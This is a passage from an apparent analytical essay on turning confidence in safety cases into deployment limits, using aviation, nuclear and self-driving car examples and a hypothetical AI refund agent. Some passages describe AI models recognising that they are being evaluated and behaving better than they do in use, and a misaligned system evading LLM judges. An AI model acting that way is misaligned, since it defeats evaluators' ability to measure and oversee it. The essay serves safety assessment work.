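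Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that most of the strange results come from applying arithmetic to unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor would reject a case with a failed test or an obviously incomplete list of hazards before calculating anything. This answers those examples well, but it doesn't provide trustworthy inputs, and Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial in which their method predicted which systems turned out to be safe. Deciding that a claim has enough support to count as true is also a judgement about confidence, made without a number.

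### More cautious uses of numbers

A developer can use the numbers only to find weak points. Slides on Assurance 2.0 from the consultancy NCC Group (2024) describe the probabilities as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs, not to deliver a verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example shows how this can work even with figures they admit they "plucked from the air". When they varied the inputs, they found that the standard for judging whether a test had passed was a major weakness. Adding a check on the specification behind that standard cut the chance of accepting an incorrect program from 33% to 13%. The exact percentages mean little, but an engineer would learn what to work on next. Finding weak points doesn't help much with sizing a deployment, which requires some idea of the actual level of doubt.

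Confidence can also be given as a range. If three claims at 90%, 85% and 80% must all be true and nobody knows how they are related, confidence that all of them are true lies between 55% and 80%. A cautious developer can size the deployment for the lower figure. The range allows for any relationship between the claims, but not for errors in the three estimates.

The developer can also put the probability inside the claim and support it with statistics. For example, if a system handles 4,602 representative test demands without failure, standard statistics gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) use this example and point out that the tests may not represent real use and that the testers may have overlooked a failure.

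They also work out how to allow for the remaining doubt. Their calculation has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula for an argument that may be flawed, but it avoids guessing the risk if the claim is false by assuming that the system then always fails. With doubt x about a claim that the failure rate is at most y, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most:

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

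This bound can never be smaller than x. With 95% confidence, it is above 5% however low the claimed failure rate is. To rely on a failure rate of one in 1,000, an assessor whose claim is one in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. The bound is this high because the formula allows for a system that fails every time, a possibility that even one successful demand would rule out.

### How regulators manage without a number

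Civil aviation has a numerical safety target that nobody can show software meets. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, which means no more than one per billion flight hours. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that demonstrating this before an aircraft enters service would take an impractical amount of testing. Western regulators therefore don't require developers to demonstrate a failure rate for design faults, including software faults. They accept evidence that the developer followed demanding practices, such as those in the DO-178C guidelines.

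These guidelines use ordered grades. According to slides by Rushby (2017), software at level A, the most critical, has to meet 71 objectives, while levels B, C and D require 69, 62 and 26. The number that require independence falls from 33 at level A to five at level D. Such grades let a regulator ask for more work where the stakes are higher without stating a probability. But Rushby argues that if level A makes a case compelling, the lower levels must make it less so, and somebody needs to know how much less. A developer choosing between 1,000 users and a million has the same problem, because it can't calculate expected harm from a grade.

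The UK nuclear regulator asks for two "legs". The developer has to show that it built the system well and provide independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider this more realistic than aviation's approach. They add that the regulator has usually applied it to systems with less extreme targets, because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection.

When confidence in a safety claim for the Sizewell B reactor fell short in the early 1990s, regulators accepted a weaker one. The reactor's software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this strongly enough. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be good enough for the software, partly because the reactor also had a simpler, non-software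 protection system that could be relied on more. After the regulators had licensed the reactor, extensive statistical testing supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

Reducing the size of an AI deployment can make a weaker safety claim sufficient, as the second protection system did at Sizewell. But nobody ever stated how confident the Sizewell assessors were or needed to be. A government advisory group later discussed an "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable" principle, but nobody had adopted it when Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues were writing.

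Frontier AI developers can't simply copy aviation's approach. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C, the aviation software standard that sets how much work is enough for a given risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini write that machine learning also undermines the established methods for checking that software meets its requirements.

### AI safety cases by the standards of safety engineering

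Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare safety cases for frontier AI with long-established practice in safety engineering. Their main complaint is that developers construct the safety argument after they have built the model, so it amounts to saying that nobody found a serious problem before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the case. They want AI safety cases to begin before training and to cover choices such as how the developer limits the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons.

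If they are right, many AI safety cases lack most of the first leg that the UK nuclear regulator demands. A high confidence figure would then mainly reflect how well the developer had tested the model, rather than how well it had built it. The comparison with engines is limited, however, because engineers can often calculate how a design choice affects an engine, while AI developers know much less about how a training choice affects a model's behaviour. Good development records may therefore justify less confidence for AI than they do in aviation.

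Feakins and colleagues also criticise a cyber template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without an argument connecting them. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim for their calculation. Their version adds reasoning, but it still has open defeaters, and they say it is incomplete. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, it would not yet qualify for a numerical confidence estimate.

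### Learning from claims that proved wrong

Weather forecasters can check their stated probabilities against what the weather did. Safety assessors could do something similar if they recorded their confidence in each claim and later counted how many claims at each level had proved false. If 10% of the claims they rated at 99% proved false, a developer should treat the next claim rated at 99% as about 90% likely to be true.

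Software faults caused two well-known failures in spaceflight. In April 1981, NASA called off the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle because its backup flight computer could not synchronise with the main ones. The cause was a timing fault in software that had already been tested extensively. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software included code from Ariane 4, in which engineers had left one calculation unprotected because the number involved could not get too large on that rocket. The number did get too large on the faster Ariane 5, and the backup unit failed in the same way because it ran the same software.

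These cases show how safety arguments go wrong. The Ariane argument was sound for the old rocket but not for the new one, and the backup shared the fault it was supposed to protect against. But the cases can't show how often this happens, because that also requires a count of the claims that held up. Graydon and Holloway suggest collecting a historical record to test whether higher confidence scores go with fewer accidents. They acknowledge that accidents are rare and that companies usually keep safety arguments confidential.

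A false claim can also go unnoticed for years. Suppose a developer claims one failure in a billion hours and the true rate is one in a million. In 10,000 hours of operation, there is only a 1% chance of a failure that would reveal the mistake. Counting every claim without an accident as correct would overstate how accurate assessors are.

To be 95% sure that no more than 1% of an assessor's "99% confident" claims are false, someone would also have to check about 300 of them and find no errors, assuming the claims are independent. No AI developer has 300 finished safety cases, but one might have that many smaller claims that it can check within weeks, such as whether monitoring will catch a planted attack within a day or whether a safeguard will withstand a new team of testers. A record of the results would show whether its assessors are generally overconfident. It would be a weaker guide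 to how well they judge the risk of catastrophes, because they have had no chance to learn whether those judgments are right.

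## How large can the first stage be?

Before a deployment starts, a developer has test results and an argument that the system will also behave well outside the tests. The test results alone support only a small first stage. Suppose a company gives its agent 30,000 test tasks and sees no serious incident, such as the agent sending one customer's bank details to another. The true incident rate might be zero, but it could also be one in 20,000, because an agent with that rate would still complete the test without an incident about 22% of the time.

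### The rule of three

To find the highest rate that plausibly fits a clean result, take the chance that n independent tests all pass, (1 − p)^n, and set it to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For small samples, the rule gives a bound that is slightly too high. With ten patients and no adverse events, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives 26%.

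Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and also applies it to subgroups. If a hypothetical trial has 3,000 patients, including 60 over 80, and none of them has a particular side effect, the bound on its rate is one in 1,000 for patients overall but one in 20 for those over 80.

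For the company's 30,000 clean tasks, the bound is one in 10,000. At that rate, a first stage as large as the test would bring three incidents on average. To keep the expected number at 0.05 or less, the stage can have at most 500 tasks, a sixtieth of the number in the test. If each user gives the agent ten tasks a day, as in the earlier example, 500 tasks is enough for fewer than two users for a month.

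*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% in this calculation means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have passed the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

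The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

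The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and even a car ten times safer would have at least one death about a quarter of the time. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. For injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths, Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough.

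Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, considered an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, well-checked backup system can stop the cars. This assessor needs only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

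Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case compatible with the assessor's beliefs. Here, the worst case is that if the cars miss their goal, they are only just more dangerous than human drivers, because that takes the most clean miles to detect. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% moves the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the clean miles only have to roughly double them. Going from 10% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 171. Each clean mile raises the odds by the same tiny proportion, so these two multiples determine the two distances.

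### The limit that researchers found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 reached the same conclusion about critical software in general: nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior beliefs should expect after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failing. Using a standard way to represent such ignorance, they found:

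Chance of lasting another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For a 95% chance of no failure, the next period can be only one nineteenth as long as the test. This limit is less strict than the one sixtieth above because it averages over all possible failure rates instead of taking one near the top of the plausible range. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

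Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants very high confidence has to start with very strong beliefs, and they doubted that a good development process could justify those beliefs. If a method has produced n systems, all of them successful, and the assessor began with no view of the method, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next one fails is still about 8%. Reducing that to 1% would take 98 successes in a row.

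In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for one failure. Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. From an experiment with six programs, they estimated how many faults developers would have to remove from each. For one program the estimate was 23, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

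Fixing a fault also interrupts the failure-free run. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident in the repair seems to be another long period without failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for AI tests that turn up failures. Testing ends when an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a previously unseen failure drops below a chosen threshold. The bound is valid however often the testers check it, so they can't get a false pass by checking repeatedly until they get a lucky result. It doesn't cover failures they have already seen, which the developer must fix or count separately.

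Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their flight-software target would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. AI developers can benefit from this when tasks are short, because they can run many copies of a model at once.

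In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. But they warned that as tests get longer, it matters more whether the test equipment and the method for judging the results are trustworthy.

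In AI testing, the judge is often another language model. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judges don't detect. If a judge misses half of all incidents, a clean result in n trials gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Counting borderline answers as harmful makes the event more common, which can make it frequent enough to test for again.

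### Adding confidence in the argument

Besides the 30,000 clean tests, the company's safety case might describe how the developers built the agent and explain why a separate filter would catch bank details before they left the system. Suppose all this evidence makes the assessors 90% confident that the incident rate is at most one in ten million. The company then needs a way to turn this 90% into a number of tasks.

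Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), give a simple formula. Let qL be the claimed failure rate, pL the confidence that the true rate is no higher, and qH the worst rate the system could have if the claim is false. Then:

Expected failure rate ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

This formula has the same form as the bound for a doubtful claim in the previous section, except that a false claim no longer means the system fails every time. In their example, an assessor is 99% confident in a failure rate of one in a billion and sure that the rate is at worst one in 1,000. The formula gives about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

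For the company, qL is 10⁻⁷, and the rule of three suggests a value for qH. If the tests resemble real use, 30,000 clean results make a rate much above 10⁻⁴ hard to believe, since an agent with twice that rate would pass only one time in 400. With 90% confidence, the bound is:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵

The company sets a risk budget of 0.05 expected incidents for the first stage. Dividing the budget by the bound gives a limit of about 4,950 tasks, or a month of use by 16 people. This is ten times what the tests alone support. With 99% confidence, the limit is about 45,500 tasks, or a month of use by 150 people, which is more tasks than the company ran in testing.

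Claiming a lower rate barely raises the limit. If the company claims a rate of one in a billion instead of one in ten million, still with 90% confidence, the limit rises from 4,950 tasks to 5,000. For a first stage, the safety team should therefore work on reducing doubt about its current claim before trying to support a stronger one.

### Expected incidents or the chance of any incident

The company could instead limit the chance that the stage has any incident at all, for example to 5%. It then has to combine the chance of an incident if the claim is true with the chance if it is false:

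pL × [1 − (1 − qL)^n] + (1 − pL) × [1 − (1 − qH)^n] ≤ 0.05

For the same hypothetical agent, the two kinds of budget give very different limits:

| Confidence in the claim | Tasks allowed with at most 0.05 expected incidents | Tasks allowed with at most a 5% chance of any incident |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,950 | 6,800 |
| 95% | 9,800 | 29,000 |
| 96% | 12,200 | 105,000 |
| 99% | 45,500 | 412,000 |
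| 99.9% | 250,000 | 503,000 |

Under the 5% budget, raising confidence from 95% to 96% more than triples the size of the stage. At 90% confidence, there is a 10% chance that the claim is false, and if it is, a long stage will almost certainly include an incident. That risk alone would exceed the budget, so the company has to keep the stage short enough that even an agent that doesn't meet the claim has a fair chance of finishing without an incident. At 99% confidence, the company can assume that a false claim will lead to an incident and still have four percentage points of its budget left. An agent with the claimed incident rate would use those up in about 400,000 tasks.

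Once doubt is smaller than the budget, it no longer has much effect on the chance of an incident, but it still affects the expected number of incidents. Over 412,000 tasks, that number is 0.45, nine times what the other budget allows, because there is a 1% chance that the agent causes about 41 incidents.

A limit on the chance of any incident makes most sense if the company would notice the first one and shut the agent down before a second. If bank details could leak unnoticed for weeks, the company should instead limit the expected number of leaks.

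### Who chooses the numbers

The risk budget is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and no test can settle it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when nobody can demonstrate the required safety in advance, one option is to accept a less strict requirement at first, and that this is a socio-political decision about acceptable risk. This suggests that an AI company's risk budget should be set by a regulator, or at least by executives who answer for the harm, rather than by the team that wrote the safety case and wants its product released.

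Even for self-driving cars, people disagree about the right standard. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (2021), Strigini lists proposed standards that range from no more dangerous than human drivers to 100 times safer. He also cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves that soon introducing cars that prevent 10% of deaths would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that prevent 90%. A budget that counts only the harm from releasing a system would miss this harm from delay. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the danger of releasing cars before they are ready, which is that a crash could cause a backlash big enough to stop the industry.

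If the budget limits the expected number of incidents, the size of the stage is proportional to the budget. If it limits the chance of any incident, changing the budget can have a much larger effect. At 99% confidence, cutting the allowed chance from 5% to 0.5% reduces the stage from 412,000 tasks to about 5,800, because the allowed chance is now smaller than the 1% of remaining doubt. For a catastrophic harm, the budget might be one expected incident in a million such stages, and on the company's figures even a single task would exceed it.

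The worst rate, qH, is a technical judgement, and people who gain nothing from a large release should make it. Bishop and colleagues say that some assessors will trust no upper bound except 1, meaning certain failure. They want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong and by how much, which would inform both pL and qH. The choice matters a great deal. With 90% confidence and a budget of 0.05 expected incidents, the company's limits are:

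| Worst rate if the claim is false | Tasks allowed |
|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 45,900 |
| One in 10,000 | 4,950 |
| One in 1,000 | 500 |
| Certain failure | 0 |

By contrast, qH hardly matters under the 5% budget at 99% confidence, because the calculation already treats an incident as nearly certain if the claim is false.

Developers can improve the worst case by preparing a fallback claim in case their main claim is false. Suppose the worst believable rate is one in 1,000, but the developer has a separate filter and is 90% confident that the rate would be no worse than one in 100,000 even if the main claim were false. The limit then rises from 500 tasks to about 4,550. Bishop and colleagues recommend both chains of fallback claims and designs with several layers of defence. The British nuclear industry has long followed a related policy. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that its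 guidelines never allow a safety case to rely on critical software failing less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection has to make up the difference.

### When test results don't carry over

All these limits assume that the 30,000 tests are independent and resemble real use. Many AI test sets contain variations on the same task. If the company wrote 1,000 tasks and reworded each one 30 times, and all the versions of a task succeed or fail together, it in effect has 1,000 tests. The rule of three then gives a worst rate of three in 1,000, and the stage at 90% confidence shrinks from 4,950 tasks to about 170. Real test sets will usually fall between these extremes.

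Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change. An error can also corrupt a program's internal state, which makes the next error more likely. Salako and Zhao found that assuming test results are independent is sometimes harmless, but in other cases, more tests without failures should eventually make an assessor less confident.

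A test without failures can make an assessor less confident that an agent is reliable. In a hypothetical case, an assessor is 99% sure that an agent fails independently on one task in 10,000. The assessor gives a 1% chance that it instead fails on a tenth of all tasks, but only in long bad spells, for instance when another company's database is out of date. The reliable agent would get through 30,000 tests without a failure about 5% of the time, while the unreliable one would do so 90% of the time because it would be tested outside a bad spell. After a clean test, the assessor's confidence that the agent is the reliable kind should therefore fall from 99% to about 85%. A single isolated failure would have been more reassuring, because the unreliable kind fails in long runs.

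As Schwarzer and Niekum pointed out, real use can also include kinds of task that are missing from the tests. If 10% of customers' requests are untested kinds, and the agent mishandles one in 1,000 of those, these failures alone make the overall rate one in 10,000. The company could restrict the first stage to the kinds of request it has tested. It would also have to keep the agent unchanged, because Kalra and Paddock, and Zhao and colleagues in 2019, treat the failure rate as constant in their calculations. Strigini notes, however, that manufacturers keep updating their systems.

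Unlike a car, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says it should be considered alongside the findings on whether the model knew it was being evaluated. The company's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model showed more signs of this awareness.

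If the agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, the company learns about its ordinary behaviour from only 3,000 of the 30,000 tests. The worst rate rises to one in 1,000 and the stage shrinks to 500 tasks. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, and adding other kinds of test may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits what evaluators can learn from any combination of results.

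The company can include this doubt in its calculation, but it can't use the tests to set the worst rate for the case in which the tests are misleading. Suppose that one percentage point of its 10% doubt is for this case, and that the agent might then cause an incident once in 100 tasks. The expected rate becomes:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁴

The first stage falls from 4,950 tasks to about 460, slightly fewer than the rule of three allowed before the company added any argument.

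## How fast can a deployment grow on a clean record?

Suppose the company serves real customers in the first stage without an incident and now wants a larger second stage. Developers often use one clean stage to justify a bigger one, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call "confidence bootstrapping". In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, they calculate how much bigger the next stage can be, using self-driving cars as their example.

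One approach is to calculate how much further operation has a high enough chance, such as 95%, of passing without a mishap. This amount is called the confidence horizon. The approach doesn't require showing that the failure rate is below a target, which would take an impractical amount of driving. The assessor decides what counts as a mishap, which could be a fatal crash, any crash, or a dangerous situation that happened to end well.

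### The chance of another clean stage

The safety case has to supply one number, P, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. A system with no such fault never causes a mishap, while a faulty one has some unknown probability q of causing a mishap on each demand. The probability that a faulty system gets through T demands without a mishap is therefore x = (1 − q)^T.

Before the first stage, the chance of T clean demands is P + (1 − P)x. To get through kT more as well, a faulty system has to last k + 1 times as long, which it does with probability x^(k+1). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a clean second stage, given a clean first one, is:

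(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows q, so x is unknown too. Bishop and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference and take whichever x between 0 and 1 gives the lowest result. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain why the worst case lies between the two extremes. If x is near 0, the fault causes mishaps so often that the clean record has almost ruled it out. If x is near 1, the fault is so rare that it probably won't show up in the next stage either. The worst case is a fault that could easily have stayed hidden so far and could easily appear in the next stage. Strigini and Povyakalo also prove that spreading the doubt over several failure rates can't give a worse result than putting it all on the worst one.

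For k = 1 and P = 0.82, the worst x is about 0.475:

(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475²) / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475) ≈ 0.95

For k = 5 and P = 0.92, the worst x is about 0.69, and the result is again just over 95%. Both agree with the table that Bishop and colleagues give, part of which is:

| Size of next stage, as a multiple of the clean record (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
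|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who thinks the system is as likely as not to have a fault can still be 95% confident that the next stage will pass without a failure, if that stage is one fifth as long as the clean record. If the next stage is 100 times as long as the record, the record adds little confidence, and P, the assessor's probability that the system has no fault, has to be almost as high as the confidence the assessor wants.

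The allowed ratio of new tasks to past tasks doesn't depend on T, the length of the record. With P = 0.92, a hundred clean tasks support 500 more and a million support five million more. The ratio depends heavily on P, so a company that overstates P will grow too fast at every stage. The method can't justify the first stage, because with no record the guaranteed chance of avoiding a mishap is only P. The company has to size that stage in some other way.

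### When nobody can claim a perfect system

Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled place, such as one that brakes a mining truck when an obstacle gets close too quickly. They don't expect it for a consumer car on public roads. A high P would be just as hard to defend for an AI agent. For complex systems, they replace "no fault" with a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the next stage.

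The refund agent's safety case gave 90% confidence in a rate of at most one incident in ten million tasks. If the company accepts a 5% chance of any incident in each stage, the first stage can have 6,800 tasks, or about 23 users for a month. The table gives k = 3 for P = 0.90 and 95% confidence, so each new stage can be three times the size of the clean record so far. A clean first stage therefore supports 20,400 more tasks, or 68 users for a month. If the second stage is also clean, the record grows to 27,200 tasks and supports about 81,600 more, or 272 users for a month. The company can't add its 30,000 test tasks to the record, because the assessors already counted them in reaching the 90% figure.

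The claimed incident rate limits how far this growth can go. At one incident in ten million tasks, an agent that meets its claim still has a 5% chance of an incident over about 513,000 tasks. No clean record can justify a larger stage under this budget, so the company can't exceed about 1,700 users for a month until it can support a lower claimed rate. Bishop and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep working on the safety case during deployment, for example through more simulated driving, to lower the claimed rate and raise confidence in it.

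A company that limits the expected number of incidents, rather than the chance of any, needs a different calculation. In their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000 and assume nothing about how bad the system is if that claim is false. About 1,000 clean demands bring the upper bound on the expected rate down to one in 10,000. With a budget of 0.05 expected incidents, the next stage could then have 500 demands. After 10,000 clean demands, the bound is just under two in 100,000, so the next stage could have about 2,700. Relative to the record, the next stage falls from half the length to about a quarter, because the bound can never fall below the claimed rate.

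Strigini (2025) shows in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that a fallback claim lowers the initial risk but stops helping after a while, because by then the clean record has itself made the worst failure rates implausible.

### From tasks to months

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing deployment uses it up faster. Suppose the agent has handled 30,000 tasks in a month without an incident, and k = 5. The record supports 150,000 more tasks. Those would take five months at the same volume, but a day and a half if the company brings in 100 times as many customers.

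How long the horizon lasts depends on the pattern of growth:

| Pattern of use | Horizon in calendar time | With k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | k × time elapsed | 5 × time elapsed |
| Rising by the same amount each month | (√(k + 1) − 1) × time elapsed | 1.45 × time elapsed |
| Doubling at regular intervals | log₂(k + 1) doubling times | 2.6 doubling times |

Bishop and colleagues derive the first two rows. When a fleet grows steadily from nothing, total operation rises with the square of time, so multiplying the total by k + 1 takes √(k + 1) times as long. This holds for any rate of car production, as long as the rate is constant. The last row follows from the same reasoning and is the worst for an AI company. If use doubles every month, the company can never use its record to predict more than 2.6 months ahead, even after years without an incident.

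Bishop and colleagues give a small example with cars on public roads. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each period, so k = 3. One car drives for a month without an accident, which supports three cars for the next month. The record is then four car-months, which would support 12 cars for a month, but the example uses nine. After those nine cars drive for a month, the total is 13 car-months, which supports 39 more, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The paper states at one point that the chance of an accident in the second month is at most 90%, but the figures imply at most 10%.

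A sudden expansion shortens the horizon at once. With k = 5 and five years of steady growth, the horizon is 7.2 years. It falls to 5.8 years if the manufacturer then doubles production, or to 4.5 years if the manufacturer quadruples it. After a fourfold increase, the horizon takes three more years without a mishap to return to 7.2.

The drop is much larger when mass production follows a small pilot. In another example, five vehicles run for two years, and the manufacturer then adds ten a month. The pilot fleet alone could have continued for ten years within the horizon, but adding the new vehicles cuts the horizon to ten months. If the manufacturer instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

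Slow growth limits how much the system is doing when a mishap happens, though it doesn't change the chance that a given number of tasks will include one. Suppose a faulty agent leaks bank details once in 100,000 tasks, and the company takes two days to notice a leak and stop the agent. The company should expect 0.02 further leaks in those two days if the agent does 1,000 tasks a day, and 20 if it does a million. Each stage of growth also has to last longer than the company takes to notice a problem, or the stage may count as clean only because nobody has found the leak yet.

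### When the past stops resembling the future

The formula assumes q is constant, so it applies only while the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and point out that one test car can't sample every region where the fleet will operate.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices every mishap. If monitoring catches only half of them, a faulty system can keep an apparently clean record for twice as long, and the horizon halves. If it catches a tenth, a record that seemed to support five times as much operation as the system has already had supports only half as much as it has already had.

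Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, base how much a clean record counts after a change on the assessor's confidence that the new version or setting is no worse than the old one. They give several grounds for such confidence. If the developer adds an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Fixing a bug is weaker grounds, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Adding an outside filter to an AI agent is similar to adding a monitor, but replacing the agent's model isn't, since the new model may fail on requests that the old one handled well.

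In one example, a car company moves from one city to another. It is 90% confident that its cars cause at most one fatal event per ten billion miles in each city, and it needs to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one per 100 million miles. Without evidence from an earlier city, the company would have to drive 75.5 million miles without a fatality. If it is also 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one, miles from the old city can replace many of the new miles, and sometimes all of them.

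In this example, after roughly 500 million miles in the old city, more miles there reduce confidence in the cars' safety in the new city. By then the cars are probably close to perfect in the old city, so claiming that they are no worse in the new one is demanding. In the worst case, the company's remaining 5% doubt falls entirely on the possibility that the cars are excellent in the old city and dangerous in the new one, which the company's stated beliefs don't rule out.

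*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to a car that moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city. In the example, adverse conditions make up 14% of situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous. After 200 clean summer situations, the assessor has 84.4% confidence in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds little. This loosens the condition that future use must resemble past use, but only when the new setting is probably easier. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

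*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) examines how far a system's record still counts after the system changes. It finds that the old record helps most while the new version has little record of its own, and that it helps more when there is stronger analysis showing that the change did no harm. For an AI model, that analysis is the difficult part, because developers know little about how retraining changes a model's behaviour.

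Frequent updates therefore leave a company with a short record, however long it has been operating. Suppose a new model made old tasks less relevant by as much as the change of season did, so that 1,000 old tasks counted as 120 new ones. A company that replaced its model every month and kept its volume constant would never have a record equivalent to more than 1.14 months of use. If nothing carried over, the record would restart at zero with each new model.

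Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, makes the same complaint about road testing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He writes that every software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate previous experience, as could every change in the environment. In a reply under the same title, Strigini (2025) agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it shows what the evidence could support under the best possible conditions. If a claim fails even then, it is certainly too optimistic.

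### The first mishap

In its simple form, confidence bootstrapping ends after a single mishap, because the system evidently has a fault and P is therefore zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation. If the goal is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, they argue, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong alarm signal.

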